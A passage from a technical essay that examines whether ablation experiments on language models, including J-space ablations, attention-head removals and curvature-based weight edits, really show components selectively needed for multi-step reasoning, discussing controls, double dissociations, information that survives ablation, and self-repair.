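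Removing the implied concept's vector from the early J-space layers left naming largely intact, but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. An equally strong disturbance along the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect on avoidance. This control matters because the researchers kept only items on which the model had done well, and scores on items selected this way tend to fall even without an intervention. A ceiling effect is still a concern because every item started with a probability of at least 0.85 for the correct name, so the ablation may have weakened naming without a visible drop in performance.

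### Fourteen tasks on Sonnet 4.5

The broadest test is a set of fourteen tasks, which Sonnet 4.5 performed with and without the ablation. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, performed them without ablation for reference.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | MMLU, odd-one-out, SQuAD, sentiment, CoLA | An option, a label, or words from the prompt |
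| Fell well below unablated Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, TriviaQA, Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets | An answer in its own words |
| Held up much better with written working than without | GSM8K in both forms | A number, with or without working |

SQuAD questions ask for a phrase from a passage, CoLA asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The study plots the results as bars, scaled so that unablated Sonnet scores the same on every task. The text gives no exact scores, and the appendix does not list the number of questions per task. Readers therefore can't calculate S (the difference in harm between two tasks) or judge how precisely the study established that the first group was unharmed.

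The Haiku scores provide a rough check for general damage, which might have made the ablated Sonnet score like a smaller model. The ablated Sonnet stayed near its normal score on MMLU but fell well below Haiku on translation. If Haiku does worse than the ablated Sonnet on MMLU, as seems likely, the two models can't lie on one rising curve in a state-trace plot. This comparison uses a small model as a stand-in for a damaged large one, and the two may have different weaknesses.

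The first two groups differ in answer format as well as in reasoning. In all five unharmed tasks, the answer is in the prompt or comes from a small set of labels, while the seven badly harmed tasks all require the model to come up with the answer itself. Answer length can't explain the split, because two-hop questions, analogies and TriviaQA also have short answers. But an ablation that made it harder to retrieve or compose an answer, without affecting the ability to recognise one, would produce the same two groups.

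Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues makes this more plausible. When they asked models to describe their experiences, removing more vectors or ablating later layers tended to make the responses less coherent. Incoherence would spoil a sonnet or a summary but might not be visible in a choice between A and B.

Some of the tasks also seem to be in the wrong group if the number of steps is what matters. To find the odd one out, a model has to work out what the other items have in common, which is the kind of unstated intermediate result that the J-space supposedly carries. Some MMLU questions also take several steps. Yet translation suffered badly, although it is not an obvious case of multi-step reasoning.

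A fairer comparison would vary the number of reasoning steps and the answer format separately. The researchers could give the two-hop questions four options each and remove the options from the one-step questions in MMLU. The two-hop scores should still fall if the ablation harms multi-step reasoning, but the MMLU scores should fall instead if it harms the model's ability to produce answers.

### Why TriviaQA fell

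The TriviaQA result conflicts most clearly with the study's account of which tasks need the J-space. The study gives one-step factual recall as an example of a task that does not need it, yet the ablation severely harmed answers to trivia questions. Some of these questions combine several clues and may need more than one step. Format may also matter, because MMLU lists the correct answer among its options, while the model has to recall it for TriviaQA.

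The ablation procedure could also explain this. Suppose the question is "Which city hosted the 1936 Summer Olympics?" The model may retrieve "Berlin" while still reading the last words of the question. At that position, the most likely next token is a question mark, and "Berlin" may not be among the top ten. If the exception is applied separately at each position, it would protect "Berlin" only once the model was about to say it. The ablation would then remove the word earlier, even though the question requires no intermediate step. Researchers could check this by also sparing every token in the correct answer at all positions.

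It is also unclear whether Gurnee and colleagues grouped the fourteen tasks before seeing the results. They don't mention a list of predictions, and say only that they chose tasks where the distinction between flexible and automatic seemed clear. Recall appears in their descriptions of both groups, since the unharmed group includes tasks that a model can solve by factual recall and the harmed group includes tasks that require recall. A prediction for each task, recorded before the ablation, would have shown whether TriviaQA's fall was a surprise.

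### Written working on GSM8K

GSM8K provides the best comparison among the fourteen tasks because the questions and correct answers are the same in both forms. Scores held up substantially better when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. General damage would tend to harm the longer answers more, so this result is evidence against it, and also against the idea that the ablation merely harms the production of text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

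Two things could exaggerate the difference. The first is that Sonnet's normal score with written working may be near the ceiling. If Sonnet solves 97% of the problems with written working and 60% without (these figures are invented), a drop of one logit on both would leave it with 92% and 36%. On the study's scale, where each task's normal score counts as 100%, these become 95% and 59%.

The second is the exception for likely next tokens. When the model is about to write an intermediate result such as "36", that number will usually be among its top ten predictions, so the ablation leaves that number's vector in place. In the direct-answer version, the model never writes "36", so the ablation can remove the vector. The ablation is therefore milder when the model writes out its working than when it answers directly. This doesn't refute the interpretation, since writing a result down is what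 triggers the exception.

### Which results have a control intervention

The random-direction control covers the two-hop questions and ordinary text, at medium strength. The chart of the fourteen tasks shows only unablated Haiku and the three strengths of J-space ablation, so two-hop reasoning is the only one of the fourteen with a published comparison against random directions. For the other thirteen, the study doesn't show whether a different disturbance of equal size would have had the same effects, for example harming translation while sparing sentiment classification.

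Ablating random directions is also a weak comparison here, since it removes little of an activation. Ablating the ten J-lens vectors probably removes much more, because the researchers chose the most active ones.

For the experiments on descriptions of experience, Gurnee and colleagues used stronger controls. They disturbed the activations by the same amount as the J-space ablation at every layer and position, but along other directions, some taken from the model's activations on unrelated text and some from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The J-space ablation made the model's descriptions detached and mechanical, while the controls left them about as experiential as before. In a separate story-writing test for wider damage, quality fell only slightly. In Haiku 4.5, however, the responses became incoherent before their tone changed. Applying the same controls to the fourteen tasks would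 fill in the missing half of the table.

An ablation of attention heads also had a good control. The researchers used the model's weights to identify the 1% of heads in the J-space layers that best copy J-lens vectors from one token position to another. They did not choose the heads by task score, so the selection could not favour chance results. They compared these heads with five random sets of heads from the same layers.

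| | Reports of a concept inserted into the activations | Positions where the likeliest next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads ablated | fell from 54% to 9% | 5% |
| Random heads ablated | did not fall | 2% |

The 45-point loss on the first measure is specific to the selected heads. Ablating them also harmed ordinary prediction more than ablating the random heads did, so the result fails a strict rule that the ablation must not harm coarse abilities more than the control does. It would pass if the rule allowed a margin of five points. The experiment supports a claim about reporting concepts but doesn't test multi-step reasoning.

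### A reproduction that found no selectivity

*JLence* is an unreviewed project by the GitHub user avalur, who rebuilt the method on a Mac and tested it on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The project reproduced five of the six main findings it tested. For example, the lens showed "Paris" in the middle layers when a prompt referred to the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. The project did not reproduce the sixth finding, selectivity.

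The project's README gives percentages for one ablation, on Gemma-2-9b-it. In layers 15 to 32, avalur removed a fixed set of 40 directions that summarise the J-lens vectors and compared this with removing a matched random subspace.

| Fall in score (%) | Multi-step tasks | Automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| J-space directions | 35.6 | 17.4 |
| Random subspace | 31.8 | 42.9 |

According to the README, the ablation isn't selective, because the two drops in performance on multi-step tasks are almost the same. But it would count as selective under most of the criteria discussed earlier. The next table treats the drops as percentage points.

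| Criterion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S above 0 | 35.6 − 17.4 = 18.2 | pass |
| Selectivity ratio of at least 2.0 | 35.6 / 17.4 = 2.05 | pass |
| Selectivity ratio above 3.0 | 2.05 | fail |
| R above 0 | 18.2 − (31.8 − 42.9) = 29.3 | pass |
| Coarse-ability harm of at most 5 points | 17.4 | fail |
| More multi-step harm than the control, and no more coarse-ability harm | 35.6 against 31.8, and 17.4 against 42.9 | pass, by 3.8 points |

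R is high mainly because ablating the random subspace did so much damage to automatic tasks. The difference between the two interventions on those tasks accounts for 25.5 of R's 29.3 points, and extra harm to multi-step tasks accounts for only 3.8. Sheng and Fu's R of 70 for an ablation that did nothing arose in the same way.

Even the last rule in the table, which compares each task separately, gives a pass only if the 3.8-point difference is real. If the two scores were independent and near 50%, distinguishing such a difference from zero would take about 1,300 questions per condition. The README doesn't give the number of questions. It describes only one random subspace for this test, and a second one could easily reverse the order.

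It is also unclear from the README whether the falls are percentage points or shares of the original score, and this affects the verdict. If they are shares, and the unablated model scored 60% on multi-step tasks and 90% on automatic ones, the J-space ablation lowered those scores by 21.4 and 15.7 points respectively. In points, the ratio would then be 1.4, which fails the 2.0 threshold, while R would still be about 25.

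The damage from ablating the random subspace is surprising. Gemma-2-9b's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so if the random subspace also had 40, it would contain on average about 1.1% of the activation's squared length. The effects of removing that much at 18 layers may add up, but a fall of 43% on automatic tasks is a reason to test more random subspaces and check the code.

It would also help to weaken the random ablation until both interventions harmed the automatic tasks equally. If its effects shrank in proportion, it would lower scores by 17.4 points on automatic tasks and about 13 on multi-step tasks. The J-space ablation would then lower multi-step scores by nearly 23 points more than the control, which would support selectivity. Harm rarely scales in exact proportion, so this is only a rough guess, but it means the published figures can't show whether the J-space ablation is selective.

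### How the reproduction differs from the original

avalur gives two reasons for the negative result. One is that the original study used much larger models. The other is that it rebuilt each activation from a learned set of vectors with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that picks a few vectors that together approximate the activation.

The second reason doesn't match the description in the original paper. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the J-lens vectors from Jacobians and the output matrix, without training any vectors. They used gradient pursuit in other experiments, such as splitting a concept's representation into parts inside and outside the J-space. When describing the ablation, they mention only the ten most strongly active vectors at each position.

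*JLence* includes a test close to this procedure. On the two Qwen models, avalur removed the most active J-lens vectors separately at each position, varying the number of vectors and the range of layers. Reasoning did not collapse. It sometimes improved, because the ablation stopped the models from writing blanks as if filling in an exam. The random control did at least as much damage. This result challenges the original claim more than the Gemma result does, but the README gives no scores for it.

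The Gemma ablation differs more from the original. It removed the same 40 directions whether the prompt was about spiders or French currency, so it could not adjust as the content of the J-space changed from one token to the next. The README doesn't mention sparing the most likely next tokens. To fit the model into memory, avalur also averaged the Jacobian for this ablation over only about 128 tokens, while the original used a thousand sequences of 128 tokens each. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten sequences were enough to beat older kinds of lens, but that is still ten times as much text as avalur used.

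Model size could matter too. In the original study, swapping the intermediate concept in a two-hop question produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5. But selectivity didn't increase steadily with size in *JLence*. avalur swapped the vectors for France and China and checked whether this changed answers about Germany. The answers changed in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, stayed the same in the 7-billion-parameter one, and changed in Gemma-2-9b-it, where "Beijing" replaced "Berlin" as the most likely capital. Gemma is from a different model family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

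avalur also repeated the experiment on the language of a passage. The models switched from "Spanish" to "French" when asked to name the language, as Sonnet had, but they also continued the passage in French. In the original, the swap covered only the question. The README doesn't say which tokens avalur's version covered, and a swap that included the passage or the new text would be more likely to change the continuation.

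### What the invited reviewers examined

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory behind the study, call the J-space selective partly because it contains only a small fraction of what the model represents. This is another sense of the word. It describes the contents of the J-space rather than the effects of removing it, which could extend to every task even though the J-space is small.

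They also accept the selectivity claim in the sense used here, citing the language experiment and the fourteen tasks as evidence that only flexible, non-routine behaviour depends on the J-space. They overstate the ablation when they describe it as massive and say it removed all the top J-space representations. It removed at most ten vectors per position and spared those for the most likely next words.

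In people, two demanding tasks interfere with each other because both need the same limited workspace. Dehaene and Naccache proposed looking for such interference in the model, and Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment in which the model copied a sentence while holding a concept in mind and doing a sum. The correct result of the sum appeared prominently in the lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only mental task. Researchers could turn this into a selectivity test by giving a model the same extra load during multi-step and coarse-ability tasks. If performance fell more on the multi-step tasks, that would support the claim without an ablation, so researchers wouldn't have to work out what the ablation had damaged.

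Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote another review in the same collection and included a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. His main question was whether models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read. He found the swaps most convincing, including those that changed the answer to a two-hop question or the planned rhyme in a poem. Swaps can show that a vector carries an intermediate result, but not which abilities survive when the whole J-space is removed. His favourable verdict on working memory therefore doesn't extend to the fourteen tasks.

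Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single-token name and to estimate the others imprecisely, so removing a vector removes only part of the concept. A task may therefore survive because the ablation missed something the task depends on. His team also found that Chinese tokens roughly meaning "what does this mean?" appeared in Qwen on ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out the context, but he warns that it is always hard to rule out that steering broke the model. He calls these results preliminary.

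### One direction or ten

A spared task is weak evidence of selectivity if the ablation was too small to harm anything. In one experiment in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), removing a single J-lens direction appeared to have no causal effect, but removing ten did have an effect.

They studied looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn, with 3.5 billion, repeats a block of four layers 16 times. For comparison, they tested Qwen 3.6 27B, an ordinary transformer. They describe the J-space content of both looped models as selectively engaged. This suggests that parameter count alone does not explain *JLence*'s negative result, although repeating layers gives these small models far more processing steps than their size suggests.

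Where an ablation takes place matters as much as how many directions it removes. Ouro rebuilds its J-space content in every loop, so an ablation has to continue through all the remaining loops to have a lasting effect. Huginn receives a fresh copy of the encoded input at each repetition. When Wang and Reid withheld this input from the eighth repetition onwards, the hidden answer fell from about 11th place in the lens to 2,749th within one repetition, and then to about 40,000th, which is no better than chance. When the model still received the input, it could restore an answer that an earlier ablation had removed. Researchers who ablate only one loop or a few repetitions might therefore find every task unharmed and wrongly conclude that the tasks don't need the J-space.

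## What a passed control does and does not establish

Suppose an ablation passes every test described so far. The multi-step score collapsed, the coarse-ability score held up, random ablations of equal size did nothing similar, and the researchers had fixed the design in advance. They conclude that the ablated attention heads carry out multi-step reasoning. The argument behind that conclusion has five steps:

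1. The ablation harmed the multi-step task more than the coarse-ability task.
2. General damage would not have caused such a difference.
3. The heads therefore contribute something that the multi-step task needs more than the coarse-ability task does.
4. The two tasks differ only in how many steps of reasoning they need.
5. The heads therefore carry out multi-step reasoning.

The scores and control interventions support the first two statements, and a careful choice of tasks supports the fourth. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if all the statements are true. When the model answers the question about the animal that spins webs, one part may work out that the animal is a spider, and a later part may retrieve the number of legs. A head between them may copy the result from one token position to another. Without that head, the model couldn't answer the question, although it could still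 classify film reviews. The head would be necessary for the multi-step task even though it only moves information.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that ablations of this kind show which parts are necessary, but not which are sufficient. To test sufficiency, they keep a proposed circuit intact and replace all other activations with those from a different prompt. If the model still behaves normally, the circuit contains everything the model needs for the task. This is stronger evidence, but it applies only to the circuit as a whole, which would also include a head that only copies "spider".

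### Single and double dissociation

An ablation that harms one task and spares another produces a single dissociation. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, explained why a single one isn't enough. If damage to the temporal lobe impairs telling objects apart by sight but not by touch, the visual ability may just be more fragile. Teuber wanted a second lesion elsewhere that impaired telling them apart by touch about as severely and spared the visual ability.

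The same reasoning applies to ablations. In this invented example, the first ablation is the targeted one from the earlier table, and the second removes a different set of heads.

| | Multi-step accuracy (%) | Coarse-ability accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 80 | 90 |
| First ablation | 35 | 84 |
| Second ablation | 76 | 55 |

The first ablation lowered the multi-step score more than the second did, while the second lowered the coarse-ability score more. If the multi-step task were just harder, or if both tasks drew on a single resource, the more damaging ablation would have lowered both scores further.

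However, a double dissociation is often impossible with the best-matched tasks. In Sheng and Fu's proofs, the model has to prove "p and q" as part of proving "(p and q) or r". An ablation that removed the "and" rule should therefore break both tasks, and no ablation should harm only the simpler one. The same is true of the problems about Maya's pencils and their single steps. To get a double dissociation, researchers need two tasks that each require something the other doesn't, such as recalling obscure facts and drawing conclusions from premises in the prompt. But tasks like these differ in more than the number of steps, so the double dissociation gives more support to the second statement in the argument and less to the fourth.

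### Recall against reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* reports a double dissociation of this kind, in which each ablation lowered one score by about 15% and the other by only 2 or 3%. The pattern is what selective ablations would produce, but the test had only 30 questions of each kind, so each large drop amounts to four or five questions if the figures are percentage points.

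Some of the reasoning questions may also have tested recall. One example gives the premises that Paris is the French capital and that France is a European country, and the model has to name the continent where Paris lies. A model can answer correctly without using the premises if it has already learned that Paris is in Europe. The other reasoning questions were puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad, which are much harder to answer from memory. In one, the model has to work out the grammar of Chickasaw from seven translated sentences.

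The claim about where the two abilities are located is weaker still. According to the paper, early layers mainly support recall and later ones mainly support reasoning. Yet only three of the 28 layers came out as consistently specialised for reasoning, and two of those were layers 1 and 2. The abstract refers to three model families, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the only model named in the description of the experiments.

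### Memorised text, facts and logic

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated memory from reasoning without first choosing components by their effect on reasoning tasks. They used curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a particular way. A change that ruins one memorised passage usually leaves other passages alone, so its average effect over many texts is small. A change to something the model uses for many texts has a large average effect. Removing the parts of the weights with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and keep what the model uses for many texts.

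They made this edit in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, and tested what was left.

| Task | Score kept after the edit (% of original) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

One-step recall suffered while multi-step logic survived, which is the opposite of what general damage usually does. Two of the comparisons are also well matched. TriviaQA appears in both the second and third rows, with and without the relevant Wikipedia page, so the same kind of question is tested with and without the need for memory. In MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics but went from 26.1% to 26.3% on computer science. The two subjects started at nearly the same level, so a difference in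 difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

The result in the bottom row looks more dramatic than it should because errors compound across tokens. For passages from the training data, the model had to reproduce 48 tokens exactly, and its success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. A per-token accuracy of 93% would be enough to produce that drop. For famous historical quotations, the model had to reproduce only eight tokens, and it succeeded 16.1% of the time, which implies a per-token accuracy of about 80%. The damage per token was therefore greater for the quotations, even though their score was higher.

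The edit did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84. A rival method for removing memorised text raised it slightly more, to 23.59, but left the model able to recite 60% of the quotations. Cui and colleagues recommend comparing two interventions that do equal damage to language modelling, and these two come close. The comparison suggests that the edited model did not lose the quotations just because it became worse at language modelling.

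Even so, this is a single dissociation. The reverse edit would remove the high-curvature parts and keep the rest, but it would probably harm recitation as well as logic, because many kinds of text rely on those parts. Reciting a passage may need both these shared parts and some storage of its own, while logic may need only the shared parts. If so, the edit removed storage that logic can do without, and the result is weak evidence about which parts perform the logic.

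The results also show that whether a recall control passes can depend on which facts it tests. Accuracy on very common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. A researcher who tested only well-known facts would have concluded that the edit spared factual recall. The effect on arithmetic varied even within a single answer. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, down to "20 + 80 + 160", and then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. An overall mathematics score would count this as a wrong answer, without showing that the model had planned the solution correctly and failed only at the addition.

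### Four dissociations at once

The most convincing double dissociations in language models come from Han and colleagues, who tested every pair of their 46 tasks in both directions. The table gives the average harm from ablating the neurons that mattered most for one task.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain (%) | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains (%) |
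|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Each domain was the most affected in one row, so no ranking of the domains by difficulty can explain these results. Han and colleagues obtained similar results with mean and zero ablation, so the choice of replacement values doesn't seem to matter much.

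The kinds of mistakes the models made are further evidence that the damage was selective. Ablating neurons for language tasks caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while ablating neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. General damage might lower either score, but there is no obvious reason it would produce these two different patterns of error.

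These dissociations show that a language model can have sets of neurons that matter far more for one kind of task than another. They don't show that a model has a part for multi-step reasoning, because they separate tasks by subject rather than by number of steps.

### Dissociation without modules

Psychologists have often taken double dissociations as evidence for modules, separate components that each perform one function. In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice put the argument in its simplest form: if modules exist, double dissociations are a good way to find them; double dissociations exist; therefore modules exist. He pointed out that this is invalid because a system without modules might also produce double dissociations.

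David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) analysed a small neural network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on a familiar meaning, impaired concrete words more. Yet the network used both parts to read both kinds of word. The opposite effects arose because concrete words had richer meanings in the model and relied more on the clean-up units. Plaut also found that equally large lesions to the same part had varying effects, so a few striking cases could mislead a researcher.

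Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, performed lesions on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked after each removal whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Removing any one of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped one or two games.

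Removing some transistors stopped only one game. A transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong* and one that stops only *Space Invaders* form a perfect double dissociation. Both would pass a selectivity control with the highest possible score, since each removal destroys one ability and leaves another untouched. But there is no "Donkey Kong transistor", an idea Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as adding binary digits. One game may depend on an operation that the others don't need, and a new game might depend on it as well.

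Defenders of the method, including Shallice, treat a double dissociation as evidence of functional specialisation rather than proof of modules. On this reading, Plaut's network is not a counterexample, because the lesions correctly showed that its two parts contributed differently to the two kinds of word. It would still be a mistake to call one part the module for abstract words.

The processor example also supports this defence. Removing the transistor did stop the game, so the causal claim was correct and only the label was wrong. Testing more tasks can expose a wrong label. If removing the same transistor also stops a spreadsheet program that uses the same operation, the transistor is not specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. The equivalent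 for a language model is a narrow task with close controls, whereas GSM8K and MMLU are more like the games.

This reply supports a weaker claim than researchers usually want to make. Given Plaut's example, they can still say that these heads matter more for multi-step tasks than for one-step tasks, but not that these heads are the multi-step reasoning module.

Whether language models have modules depends partly on how researchers look for them. In five models, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for five grammatical and word-level tasks with circuits for five tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts. The two groups of circuits shared few components, which suggests separate modules. But the circuits within the grammatical group also had little in common with each other. When the researchers instead tested whether a circuit for one task could perform another, circuits did better on tasks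 from their own group. So the two groups differed in what their circuits could do, but the grammatical tasks did not share a single network. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that ablation can isolate circuits for particular language functions, but describes the architecture as a whole as densely entangled and distributed.

### Moving the computation to another prompt

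Quirke tested attention heads that had already passed a selectivity control by moving their activations into other prompts. If a head carries an operation such as addition, this might make the model add there too. The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five families of single-step problems: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence that the clock-time heads carry their operation grew at first but did not hold up.

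| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Does removing the heads harm clock problems more than others? | Yes, nearly four times as much as the next most affected family |
| Decoding | Can a simple classifier read the kind of problem from the selected heads? | Yes, with 77–91% accuracy across Qwen's families |
| Restoration | Does putting back the leading head's normal activation repair the harm? | Yes, 82% of it when restored while the model reads the prompt |
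| Transfer | Does the leading head's activation carry "add" into a subtraction prompt? | No |

For the transfer test, Quirke took the leading head's activation from a prompt whose answer was a time some hours later and inserted it into a matching prompt whose answer was a time some hours earlier. The log-probability of the later time rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. On its own, this looks like a successful transfer of addition.

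The controls show otherwise. In one control, the two prompts asked for the same operation but differed in other ways, so there was no operation to transfer. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338, more than in the real test. The head was apparently carrying information about the whole prompt, and unrelated answers in the same format also became more likely.

Another control checks whether the activation carries the answer instead of the operation. Suppose the source prompt is 8 + 1 and the target is 8 − 1. If the model becomes more likely to answer 9, the activation may have carried either "add" or "9". The researcher repeats the test with 3 × 3 as the source, which has the same answer but a different operation. If this makes 9 just as likely, the first result is not evidence that addition was transferred.

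Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads whose activation mattered mainly while the model was reading the prompt, so they seemed the best candidates for carrying an operation. None passed the transfer test. In five cases the inserted activation had almost no effect or made the source answer less likely, and in the other three the effect was too broad to count as moving an operation.

A selectivity result can depend on the measure. Ablating the arithmetic heads in Qwen reduced the log-probability of correct answers by 0.364 in arithmetic and by at most 0.051 in any other family. But when Quirke counted exact answers, the ablation spoiled 9.2% in arithmetic and up to 10.0% in other families, mostly in clock problems. The leading head seems to help the model favour the right answer at the end rather than work out the sum.

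The transfer test may be too strict. The prompt still contains the instruction to subtract, and the heads that Quirke left alone can still read it. Their combined effect might outweigh one inserted activation, even if that activation does encode "add". Quirke's checks support this concern. Adding a vector known to encode a task raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, the intervention did override the prompt's instruction in one of three training runs. The other two runs never formed a strong signal of the kind the intervention was meant to change.

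Quirke also ran the full set of controls on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem family, and nearly all the problems had one step. The one extension to two steps used expressions such as (a + b) × c in Qwen. A direction that reliably distinguished plus from minus never made the model give the answer for the other operation, in 32 attempts each way. With no successes in 32, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%. These results show that heads can be selectively necessary, readable and restorable without giving any sign of carrying an operation, though they don't prove that the heads carry none. Passing those tests therefore isn't enough to say that a head "does addition".

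### Information that survives the ablation

Researchers who ablate a direction tend to assume that they have removed the information it encodes, and therefore that a spared task didn't need that information. The third statement in the argument relies on this unstated assumption. Jiang found that newly trained classifiers could usually still read the information after the ablation, which undermines the inference whether a task fails or survives.

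In one set of experiments, small models processed a string of brackets and output the nesting depth at each position. Removing the direction that a classifier used to decode the depth reduced a model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new classifier could still decode the depth as well as before. The ablation had disrupted the form in which the model used the information without removing the information itself.

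The opposite error is to conclude that a model doesn't use some information because an ablation barely lowered its accuracy. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba model, which is not a transformer, to report whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing one direction lowered its accuracy by only 0.02%. Activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the ablation had removed almost nothing, and the small drop doesn't show that the model didn't use the information.

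Jiang then switched to the repeated projection from amnesic probing. This reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The information that had looked unimportant before the switch was therefore essential to the models' accuracy.

An ablation can pass a selectivity control even when both tasks need the information it targets, because one task may rely on a copy that the ablation leaves intact. Suppose a model stores an animal's identity in two places. It uses one copy to answer a multi-step question about the animal's legs and the other to answer a one-step question about its name. Ablating the first copy ruins the multi-step answers but not the names, so S is large. A researcher might wrongly conclude that only the multi-step task needs the animal's identity.

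Training a new classifier after the ablation can detect this and takes little compute. If the classifier can still identify the animal, the researcher can say that the multi-step task depends on a particular copy or format of that information, but not that the coarse-ability task works without the information. However, a linear classifier will miss information stored in a more complicated form, and Jiang's tests were limited to small models and simple formal tasks. Removing many directions can also cause general damage. On the bracket task, even random removal became noticeably harmful beyond 32 directions.

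The result also depends on which layer is ablated. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, classifiers read the information best several layers after the point where removing a single direction did the most harm. Researchers who choose the layer with the best classifier may therefore ablate too late in the model and find both tasks unharmed for that reason.

### Redundancy and self-repair

A whole component can also have a backup. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of head ablations, Kadem and Zheng (2026) criticise the assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. The assumption fails when two heads do the same job, because neither seems to matter when only one is removed.

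This affects the search for heads as well as the final test. Quirke ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, so two perfectly redundant heads would each score zero and be left out. The selected heads show no sign of being redundant with each other. For digit problems in Llama, the harms from removing the five heads separately add up to 0.631 in log-probability, while the harm from removing them all together was 0.545. If they had been redundant, the joint harm should have exceeded the sum. Quirke measured every subset of the five, which reveals redundancy among them but can't detect backup heads outside the set.

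When a component is ablated, later layers compute on the altered residual stream, and their new outputs may make up for part of what was removed. Researchers call this self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) found heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit that normally contribute little but start copying the right name when the usual heads are ablated. A small drop in performance may therefore reflect the model's recovery rather than a small contribution from the ablated head.

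Redundancy usually hides a real effect, but it can also create false selectivity. Suppose a set of heads contributes equally to multi-step questions and sentiment classification, but other heads can compensate for its loss only on sentiment. Ablating the set will lower the multi-step score and leave the sentiment score intact, just as it would if the set had no role in sentiment. This problem may be common, since simple tasks like sentiment appear far more often in training and models may have more ways of doing them. Ablating random control heads won't reveal the problem, because those heads may have no role in either task.

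Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, a researcher can partly check whether later components compensate for an ablated head. The researcher subtracts the head's contribution from the final sum while holding the outputs of all later components at their normal values. If this lowers the log odds of the correct sentiment label by 2, but an ordinary ablation lowers them by only 0.3, later components have made up most of the loss and the head does take part in the task. If neither method has an effect, the evidence that the head is selective is stronger but still not conclusive, because holding later components fixed also hides any contribution the head makes by passing information to them.
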